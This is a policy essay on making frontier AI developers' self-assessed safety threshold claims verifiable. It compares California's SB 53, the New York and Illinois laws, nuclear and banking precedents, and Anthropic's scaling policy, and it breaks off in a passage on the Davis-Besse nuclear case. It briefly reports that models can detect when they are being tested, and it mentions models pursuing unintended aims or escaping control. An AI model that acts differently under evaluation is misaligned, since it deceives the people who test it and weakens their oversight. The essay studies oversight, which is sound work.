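# Enforcement backstops for self-assessment: how to make a company's own safety judgments credible

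## What self-assessment means and why it needs a backstop

In regulation, self-assessment means that the regulated party decides for itself whether it complies with a rule or has crossed a threshold, and then reports the result. Governments rely on it in taxation, pollution control, banking, aviation and many other fields, including in the first laws on the most capable AI models. Its weakness is that the party giving the answer also gains most from a favourable one. A self-assessment regime therefore needs a backstop, which is something outside the company's own judgment that makes a false or careless answer damaging to the company or likely to be discovered.

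An income tax return is a familiar example of self-assessment. The taxpayer adds up her income, applies the rules, works out what she owes and signs. The tax office usually doesn't redo the calculation. This works reasonably well for wages, because the employer sends the tax office its own record of what it paid and a computer can compare the two figures. It works much less well for cash earnings, because there is no second record to compare.

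Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, make similar declarations. The major ones publish a safety framework, which sets out the company's risk thresholds, its tests and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, it wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would cross its threshold for high risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage as one of several signs of rising capability. OpenAI was saying that its models had not yet crossed the threshold. This is a threshold claim, a developer's statement that a model has, or has not, reached a capability or risk level named in its safety framework. OpenAI had picked the tests,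 run them and interpreted the results, and no third party had reported the results separately, the way an employer reports a worker's pay to the tax authority. OpenAI had also set the threshold itself, whereas a taxpayer has to use the legislature's definition of income.

### Why regulators leave the judgment to the company

The usual reason for relying on self-assessment is that developers know the most about their models. Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier labs "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". Developers can also question a model before it is trained to refuse dangerous requests, while outsiders normally see only the finished product. A government agency that wanted to judge a model's biological risks itself would have to hire virologists and people skilled at drawing out hidden abilities, give them secure premises, and repeat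 the work for each release.

A review would also have to be quick, because risk levels can change within months. In February 2025 OpenAI rated the risk as "Medium" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and model autonomy; by April it was describing its models as on the cusp of the next level in biology. Google wrote in its document on Gemini 2.5 Pro that revisions over the following few months might reach its critical level for cyberattacks. A review that took a year could easily end up describing a model that most customers had stopped using. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology.

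*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the same difficulty as a dilemma about evidence. Legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Having companies assess their own models and publish the evidence lets legislators act now and learn something for the next law.

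California also adopted self-assessment because the governor would sign a bill that made an existing practice compulsory. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to undergo yearly independent audits and build in a full shutdown capability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts that its successor, SB 53, passed a year later without either provision. By then the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The legislature's findings, in the text of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), call this an industry best practice, and their only criticism is that not every developer reports consistently enough.

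### A lie, a bent judgment, an honest error

A false threshold claim can come about in different ways. The simplest is a lie, where the company knows that its model has crossed the line and tells the public that it has not. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues takes its precedents from tobacco and oil. In 1954 cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements stressing the uncertainty of the science, while privately funding research that confirmed the danger. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. The report is careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies, and examples from two notorious industries don't show how common lying is. But they do make it hard to assume that a company will publish damaging research it holds.

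A company's safety judgment can be biased without anyone lying. A team with a launch date and test results close to a safety threshold has to decide which tests count, how hard to push the model before concluding that it cannot do something, and whether one alarming score is signal or noise. The team can defend each choice even when all of them favour the launch. Anthropic faced this sort of uncertainty with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and added stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Another company with the same results might have truthfully reported that it had found no conclusive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, and decided not to add the safeguards.

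There is also a serious risk that a developer with no wish to deceive and no launch date to meet will misjudge its model's safety, because the tests are poor. Bommasani and colleagues describe evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc", with few methods for drawing out what a model can do. They also report new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a test may understate the harm a model could do in use.

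The right remedy depends on why a self-assessment is wrong. The threat of a fine may deter a lie, but it does little about a mistake that nobody at the company has noticed. A second measurement by someone else will catch some mistakes, and some judgments biased by the company's interests, provided that person does not share those interests. From outside, lies, mistakes and biased judgments all look like an error in a published document. Telling them apart takes the raw test results, the drafts and the objections that colleagues raised, which the company holds. The distinction also matters legally, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses one that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". This defence protects a careful developer who was wrong but not one who lied, and lawyers will dispute whether it covers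 a biased judgment.

### What a backstop has to do

Deterring false self-assessments requires detecting them, proving them to the standard that a court or regulator demands, and imposing a consequence that hurts the company. If any one of these is missing, the other two have little effect. A ruinous fine for a lie that nobody can discover deters about as much as no fine, and a leak that everybody believes but nobody can substantiate may hurt the company only briefly.

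Tobacco is again an example, this time of a sanction that came late. Robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. The four largest American manufacturers settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general in 1998, and Bommasani and colleagues put the payments over the settlement's first 25 years at between $200 billion and $240 billion. This enormous sanction came some four decades after the evidence, and followed litigation that had made the companies' own documents public.

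Five kinds of backstop recur across regulated industries, and they divide the work unevenly.

| Backstop | Detects a false claim? | Proves it? | Sanctions it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-statement penalties | No | No; they fix what someone else must prove | Yes, by fine |
| Audits | Yes, for whatever the auditor examines | Partly, through the auditor's records | No; the auditor reports and others act |
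| Insiders who report | Yes, including bent judgments | Often, with documents and testimony | No |
| Lawsuits | Seldom; most follow a harm or a leak | Yes, when a court orders disclosure | Yes, by damages |
| Investors and customers | Sometimes, through their own checks | Partly, if a contract lets them see records | Yes, by withdrawing money or business |

Penalties for false statements do only one of a backstop's jobs, and they are the easiest part to enact. All three American states with frontier AI laws have them. California and Illinois also protect employees who report, but New York does not. Only Illinois requires independent audits.

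### The rules for AI developers in December 2026

The oldest layer is the voluntary safety framework, which binds only the company that wrote it and which that company can rewrite. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The accord gives the companies a common outline but doesn't compel them to follow it, and it leaves the threshold judgment to each company. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to set up internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord morally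 binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but that the pledges remain voluntary.

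California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, was the first American statute aimed at frontier AI. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for when a model becomes capable of contributing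 to a catastrophe, because the statute does not set them. The developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses those thresholds, comply with that framework, and summarise its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model.

Determining whether the law covers a developer itself involves some self-assessment, since the developer is the one who can count its own computing operations. The legislature seems to have recognized this, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who meets them.

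The New York and Illinois laws copy this design, and neither is in force yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) traces the act's framework requirements and definition of catastrophic risk directly to the California text. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill in July. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) presents it as part of a push by states to build a national framework in the absence of federal rules. The Illinois law uses California's compute and revenue thresholds. Its disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois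 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In both states, as in California, the developer decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. The Illinois auditor will check the developer's compliance with the law, which is a different task from repeating that decision.

The EU AI Act reaches further, covering companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union wherever they are based. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, pose "systemic risk". Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The company still makes the initial judgment, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Despite that difference, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an "emerging consensus"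 among American states and foreign governments on published safety frameworks as the core of regulation.

Federal action has not displaced any of the three state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump threatened to override state AI rules and called on Congress to legislate, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* describes the state laws as the only enforceable guardrails against catastrophic misuse. A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its provisions on frontier models closely track the state laws it would override (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), so its passage would mostly move self-assessment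 from state to federal law. A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would let the federal government stop a release, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), so the developer would no longer make the final decision. Neither draft had become law by early December. Writing after the midterm elections in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith, Klaassen and Klonick expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections and treat a federal standard as only a possibility.

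The states have left some room for federal rules to replace their own. California may accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. Illinois will defer to a federal standard only if it requires audits as rigorous as the state's.

### "Trust but verify"

The thinking behind the state laws comes from the California report of June 2025. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked the scholars Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. Their group proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which government would use developers' expertise instead of trying to replace it, and would make sure that outsiders can check what companies report.

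Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that disclosure does not meet the second condition. Independent scientists had published the case against smoking, yet the manufacturers still confused the public about it. The report therefore recommends outside evaluation, legal protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, as well as publishing safety information. It argues that honest developers stand to gain, because a company whose safety practices are public and independently verified has less to fear from lawsuits than one whose practices are suspect.

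In Ziosi's account, SB 53 requires companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify it. The statute supports the first part of that description better than the second. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years, which could help someone later prove what the company knew. But the law does not require anyone outside the company to repeat a test or examine the raw results. A large developer must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in its assessments, but the law appears to allow it to use none.

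## Writing a safety claim that can be proved false

A company can avoid breaking SB 53's ban on false statements by taking care to be right, or by saying things too vague to be wrong. Vagueness is easier, and it weakens every backstop, because auditors and employees who come forward have no specific claim to prove false.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents much of the company's case as numbered claims. One is that catastrophic harm from "unknown pervasive misalignment", roughly a model that consistently pursues aims its makers neither intended nor noticed, is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Even an outsider with access to all the company's documents would struggle to prove this false. A catastrophe would not disprove it, because somewhat likely outcomes often fail to happen, and a year without one would not confirm it. The outsider might show that the company privately believed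 something else, but would need evidence such as a candid internal email.

Vague wording is often honest, since the people who write it may not know the probability more precisely. But an uncertain claim can still be checked. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, anyone can check whether it rained on about 30 of them.

### What the claim should contain

A threshold claim that somebody could later disprove needs eight things.

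1. The threshold, copied from the safety framework with its version number, so that a later rewrite cannot change what the company claimed.
2. The exact model version and how the testers set it up. A model that refuses dangerous questions may look harmless until someone removes the refusals.
3. The tests and the effort behind them: how many experts took part, for how long, with what tools, and how much computing power the model could use on each task. "We found no evidence" means little after two afternoons.
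4. The margin. The company writes down the result that would count as crossing before it runs the test, and afterwards reports how far short the model fell.
5. Contrary evidence and internal dissent, with the reasons for overruling them.
6. The name of the person who decided, with a signature, as finance chiefs sign for company accounts.
7. The records (raw outputs, grading sheets, drafts), where the company keeps them and for how long. SB 53's five-year rule covers the full versions of redacted documents, which may not include the raw results.
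8. A date on which the claim lapses, and the events that reopen it sooner, such as further training, new tools or the failure of a safeguard.

The margin matters most, because without it the company has not agreed on any result that would prove it wrong. The item on dissent is useful because lawyers can argue for years over whether omitting an objection was material. If the company has to write "no member of the testing team disagreed", and one did, the statement is false.

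*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers, the filters that catch questions about biological weapons, had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict, and it deserves credit for saying so. If that verdict had listed a safeguard failure as an event that would reopen it, the company would have had to revise it as soon as it found the fault, whether or not it wanted to.

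### How nuclear operators justify a "no"

American nuclear plants change too often for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve every new pump or rewritten procedure. Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the calculated consequences of a range of accidents. Under a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, the operator itself decides whether a change needs the NRC's prior approval. It must apply for a licence amendment if the change alters the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria.

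Under four of the eight criteria, the operator needs approval if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report already analyses, the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions, the consequences of such an accident, or the consequences of such a malfunction. Two more require approval if the change would make possible a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new kind of result. The seventh protects the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel. The eighth requires approval for departing from the calculation methods used in the report to establish the plant's safety.

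"More than minimal" would be too vague on its own, but NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, sets numerical thresholds. A change generally needs approval if it raises an accident's frequency by more than 10 per cent or more than doubles the likelihood of a malfunction. For radiation doses, the increase may be at most a tenth of the difference between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit. If the calculated dose from an accident is 15 rem and the limit is 25, the difference is 10 rem, so the operator may add up to 1 rem without approval.

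The criterion on methods stops an operator from changing a "yes" to a "no" by switching to a more favorable calculation. AI safety frameworks have no equivalent, although developers revise their tests and thresholds every few months.

When the operator concludes that it needs no amendment, it must write down its reasons. It keeps the evaluations for changes to the plant until the licence ends, and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. Years later, an inspector can still check the reasoning against the eight criteria without repeating the engineering.

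That opportunity is only as useful as the inspection. Southern California Edison relied on the rule when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and neither of the plant's reactors ran again. In 2014 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency's inspectors had reviewed Edison's evaluation and missed shortcomings in it. The written record let investigators establish this, but only after the reactors had shut down.

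### How regulators score a bank's own forecasts

Some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses, which gives them a reason to build optimistic ones. Supervisors therefore test the models against actual trading results. Each day the model produces a "value at risk", a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 per cent of trading days, and the next day's trading shows whether it did. Since 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, has counted the days when losses exceed this figure, under a rule that bankers call the traffic light.

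An accurate model should produce about 2.5 misses in 250 trading days, roughly a year. The more misses, the larger the multiplier the bank must apply to its modelled capital figure.

| Misses in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

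If a bank's model gives a daily value at risk of $10 million and an average capital figure of $200 million, the bank must hold $300 million in the green zone. If it loses more than $10 million on seven days in the year, the requirement rises to $366 million, and after ten such days it rises to $400 million. Nobody has to prove that the bank lied or was careless for the requirement to rise. These figures leave out a separate charge for risks that the bank cannot model.

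The zones allow for luck. An accurate model has about an 11 per cent chance of producing five or more misses in a year, but about a 0.03 per cent chance of producing ten or more. Supervisors therefore listen to explanations in the yellow zone but presume the model is faulty in the red zone. The test can also pass a faulty model. A bank whose losses exceed the figure on 2 per cent of days, twice as often as it claims, still has a 44 per cent chance of finishing the year in the green zone.

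These multipliers come from chapter MAR32 of the Basel Framework, which took effect internationally in January 2023 and calls the middle zone amber. The older scale runs from 3 to 4, and banks in the European Union and Britain have stayed on it because their regulators postponed the change to 2027 or later. The new rules base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. But the committee kept value at risk for the traffic light, partly because a count of misses is much easier to check. A regulator can sensibly ask for an informative number and also require a second one that it can test.

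Unlike banks, AI developers have no daily losses to check their risk estimates against. A company that wrongly decides that its model cannot help build a biological weapon may get no sign of its mistake until someone builds one. But developers could make smaller forecasts that can be checked, such as how many times outsiders will break a model's safeguards in the next quarter, or how the next group of experts will rate the help the model gives. If a company's forecasts kept erring in the same direction, that would show that its judgment is biased, and a regulator could respond as the Basel rule does, by requiring a larger safety margin.

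### Anthropic's policy, clause by clause

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. Its most measurable threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if automation "dramatically" accelerates AI progress.

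The policy defines dramatic acceleration as a doubled rate of progress, with two years' progress made in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (nine times nine) in a year. To qualify, the rate of progress must be double what the company would have expected and double the fastest pace it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause, and further acceleration must seem likely.

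This is far better than "low", but the policy refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities" without naming an index that measures them. The baseline has also changed. In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, which gave outsiders a fixed comparison. The company revised the definition in April and again in July, and explained in its list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also resolved an ambiguity by stating that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools are making research much faster but overall progress is steady or slowing. A rule like the nuclear one would require outside approval for such changes. Anthropic's board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to help oversee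 it.

Almost immediately, it was unclear whether the doubling test had been met. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two, judged that figure more likely too high than too low, and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

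Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that the threshold looks already crossed. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment. She also notes that Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR estimates that the speed-up is about twofold, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 for that estimate.

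The dispute shows why numbers are useful in a safety claim, since people can argue productively about whether 1.97 is close enough to 2. It also shows why a number needs a margin. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible as a central estimate but misleading as a summary of what the company knew. Under a rule that treated the threshold as crossed once the top of the plausible range reached 2, the company would have had to word its claim differently. Outsiders still could not have fully checked the claim, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

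A safety claim can be weak in the work behind it as well as in its wording. When METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case rested on a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. If the claim had listed the tests done and the effort put into them, any careful reader could have seen these problems.

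The higher of the policy's two weapons thresholds covers models that can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons. Version 3.0 used looser wording, referring to models that could "significantly help" threat actors. The current text describes a well-resourced team that could use the model for work, from design to dissemination, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes specify that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that the specialists might number in the hundreds, and that "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These details are enough for someone to design a trial, but the policy does not give the success rate that would count as crossing the threshold, or explain how a safe exercise should stand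 in for actual weapons work.

Anthropic's recommendations for what should follow once a model crosses a threshold are much harder to test. For each threshold, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise to require a strong argument, and to delay development if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models. But the policy has no test for whether an argument is strong, and Anthropic concedes that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate.

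Anthropic's plans for improving its safeguards are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The policy describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and the company will grade itself on them.

| Clause in version 3.4 | What would show a breach | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | A calendar | Hardly anywhere |
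| Share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees | The distribution list | Hardly anywhere |
| Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Internal records that date the determination | The company decides when it has "determined" this |
| Recognise the AI research threshold when progress doubles | A capability index and an agreed baseline | The choice of index and baseline, and the cause of the speed-up |
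| Recognise the novel-weapons threshold when a model can replace scarce specialists | A trial with a suitable team | How well a safe task stands in for a weapon |
| Require a "strong argument" when clearly ahead of competitors | The policy does not specify | Almost everywhere |
| Pursue the roadmap's goals | The company's own grades | The company can change the goals |

The clauses that are easiest to prove false are about procedure, and the policy's yearly outside compliance review covers only procedure, so a company could pass every year while being wrong about every threshold. The requirement for outside review of a risk report also depends on the company's own judgment. It applies only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold,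 no outside review of the report is required. The company can still invite reviewers, as it did with METR, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has the most precise number of the three companies. Its "Critical" level for AI self-improvement is either a superhuman research agent or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. The level below, "High", is vaguer. It covers a model that helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024.

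The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates but gives no multiple. A doubling of the rate of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level, and Google could argue that it did or did not meet its own threshold. The three companies could therefore truthfully make similar-sounding claims about models with very different effects.

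On weapons, all three rely on words such as "meaningful" or "significant" to describe how much a model helps, but OpenAI and Anthropic also set a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares the help its model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold makes the comparison with the AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps a company from comparing each model only with the one before it, which could make each increase look small even if the total increase was large.

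### Rewriting the Mythos 5.2 judgment

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, which it calls CB-2.

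Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the evidence from the company's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. People used the model in two exercises, one on a problem involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on a problem involving rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. However, no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

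Mowshowitz agrees with the decision. He thinks Anthropic's marginal judgments come down to "vibes", though mostly good ones, and complains that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He also doubts the method will catch a sudden jump in advance. The estimate of time saved had nearly doubled in one step, so the conclusion depended heavily on the low feasibility scores and the failures of judgment. A checkable version would state this dependence. In the version below, italics mark invented details.

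> Claude Mythos 5.2, as released on 9 November 2026 *and tested with its biology safeguards off*, does not cross the novel-weapons threshold in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Sixteen people used it on a bacteriophage task and sixteen on a rare-earth task. *Before the exercise, Anthropic decided that a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 from any team would count as crossing, and that a 5 would require a second exercise.* The highest score was 3.
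>
> Some evidence points the other way. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said that they could not have finished in time. *Two of nine internal reviewers thought that product faults had held the teams back and that the scores understate the model. Anthropic overruled them because the lowest-scoring teams reported no such faults.*
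>
> *The Responsible Scaling Officer signed this statement. Anthropic will keep the transcripts and grading sheets for ten years. The judgment lapses on 9 May 2027, or sooner if the company trains the model further, gives it new laboratory tools, or learns of an outside exercise that scores 5 or more.*

The doubt about product faults has a basis, because the teams reported "significant operational issues" that did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. Such faults lower the scores, so they belong with the contrary evidence.

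Several people could now prove the statement wrong. A grader could produce a sheet with a 7 on it, an employee could show that the company chose the figure of 6 after seeing the results, or another laboratory could repeat the exercise and get a different result. None of them could directly prove that the model would fail to help a real weapons programme, because the exercises are stand-ins and experts must judge what a feasibility score implies about weapons. The rewritten statement clearly separates the measurement from the opinion, which matters because courts treat opinions more leniently than facts.

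### The case against fixed tests

Developers have a serious objection to specifying tests in advance, and Anthropic has made it from experience. Its earliest policy specified such tests, but in October 2024 the company dropped them, along with a sixfold safety buffer below each threshold and a rule that testers use 1 per cent of the model's training compute to draw out its abilities. Anthropic's list of changes explains that predefined tests may miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Testing every three months had also pushed teams to evaluate frequently at the expense of thoroughness.

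There are good arguments against keeping the same test for years. A list of tests written in 2023 would be nearly useless for a model that formalises the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, as Mythos 5.2 did, and developers may be tempted to train towards a fixed test. But a company can choose a new test for each release and still write down, the day before it runs the test, which result would change its mind. Banks can rebuild their risk models when they like, with their supervisors' approval, and their misses are still counted in the same way.

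A developer that replaces a test could run both the old and new versions on the same model, so that readers can see whether a "no" came from the model or from the change of test. If publishing a trigger score would help someone build a weapon, the developer could file the score with a regulator before testing and say publicly only that it had done so.

Companies would still have to use judgment, and they would sometimes be wrong. A more practical problem is that a company has little reason to go first. Under a law that punishes false statements, a developer that publishes a trigger score takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. The California legislature could remove the competitor's advantage by requiring every large developer's published framework to state, for each test, the result that would count as crossing the threshold.

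## Penalties for false statements and what must be proved

A claim specific enough to check will sometimes be wrong, so a law against false statements has to define when a wrong claim is an offence. The government usually has to prove that the company made a false or misleading statement and that the falsehood was material, meaning important enough to affect somebody's decision. Most such laws also require proof of a state of mind, such as knowing that the statement was false.

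What the company said is rarely in dispute, since it published the statement or sent it to an agency. SB 53's ban on false statements isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so it should also cover a blog post or an interview with the chief executive.

Falsity is harder to prove when the statement is an opinion. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a pharmacy company's share offering, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. *Omnicare* interpreted a securities statute, but a court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that says "we believe the model does not cross our threshold" and omits that half its testers disagreed.

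Materiality depends on the audience. A false statement to a federal agency is material if it could have influenced the agency's decision, even if it fooled nobody. In securities law, the test is whether a reasonable investor would have thought it important. SB 53 doesn't define "material" or specify whose decisions count. If a developer reports that 40 biologists tested its model when only 25 did, the difference might matter to a state official deciding whether to ask further questions but not to most of the public.

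### How state of mind separates lies from mistakes

Legislators can choose among four standards, and their choice largely determines whether the law reaches lies alone or also biased judgments and honest errors.

| Standard | What the government must prove about the company's state of mind | Lie | Biased judgment | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing | Punished | Punished | Punished |
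| Negligence | A careful company would have known better | Punished | Usually punished | Punished only if careless |
| Recklessness | It saw a serious risk that the statement was false and made it anyway | Punished | Punished if someone had raised the doubt | Excused |
| Knowledge | It knew that the statement was false | Punished | Usually excused | Excused |

The choice of mental-state standard matters most for biased judgments. A team that has convinced itself the answer is "no" doesn't know that the answer is false, so a law that requires knowledge usually won't cover it. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need something like a memo warning that the test was too weak, along with evidence that the people in charge read it and went ahead. Under a negligence standard, the prosecutor could argue that a careful developer would have repeated the test, even if the team sincerely believed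 its answer.

Knowledge is especially hard to prove against a company because different employees know different things. A tester may know that an evaluation failed while the executive who approves the system card does not. American courts usually look for at least one employee who had the required knowledge, and they disagree about whether a prosecutor can combine what several people knew. This gives a company a reason to keep bad news away from whoever writes its public statements. Courts limit this tactic by treating people as if they knew the truth when they suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it.

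### Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked operators about cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. It wanted the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, preferred to wait until its refuelling shutdown the next spring. In letters and meetings that autumn, it assured the NRC that its past inspections were good enough to make waiting safe. In fact, crusted boric acid from leaking coolant had covered part of the vessel's lid and hidden some of the nozzles from the inspectors. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant, but the agency agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002.

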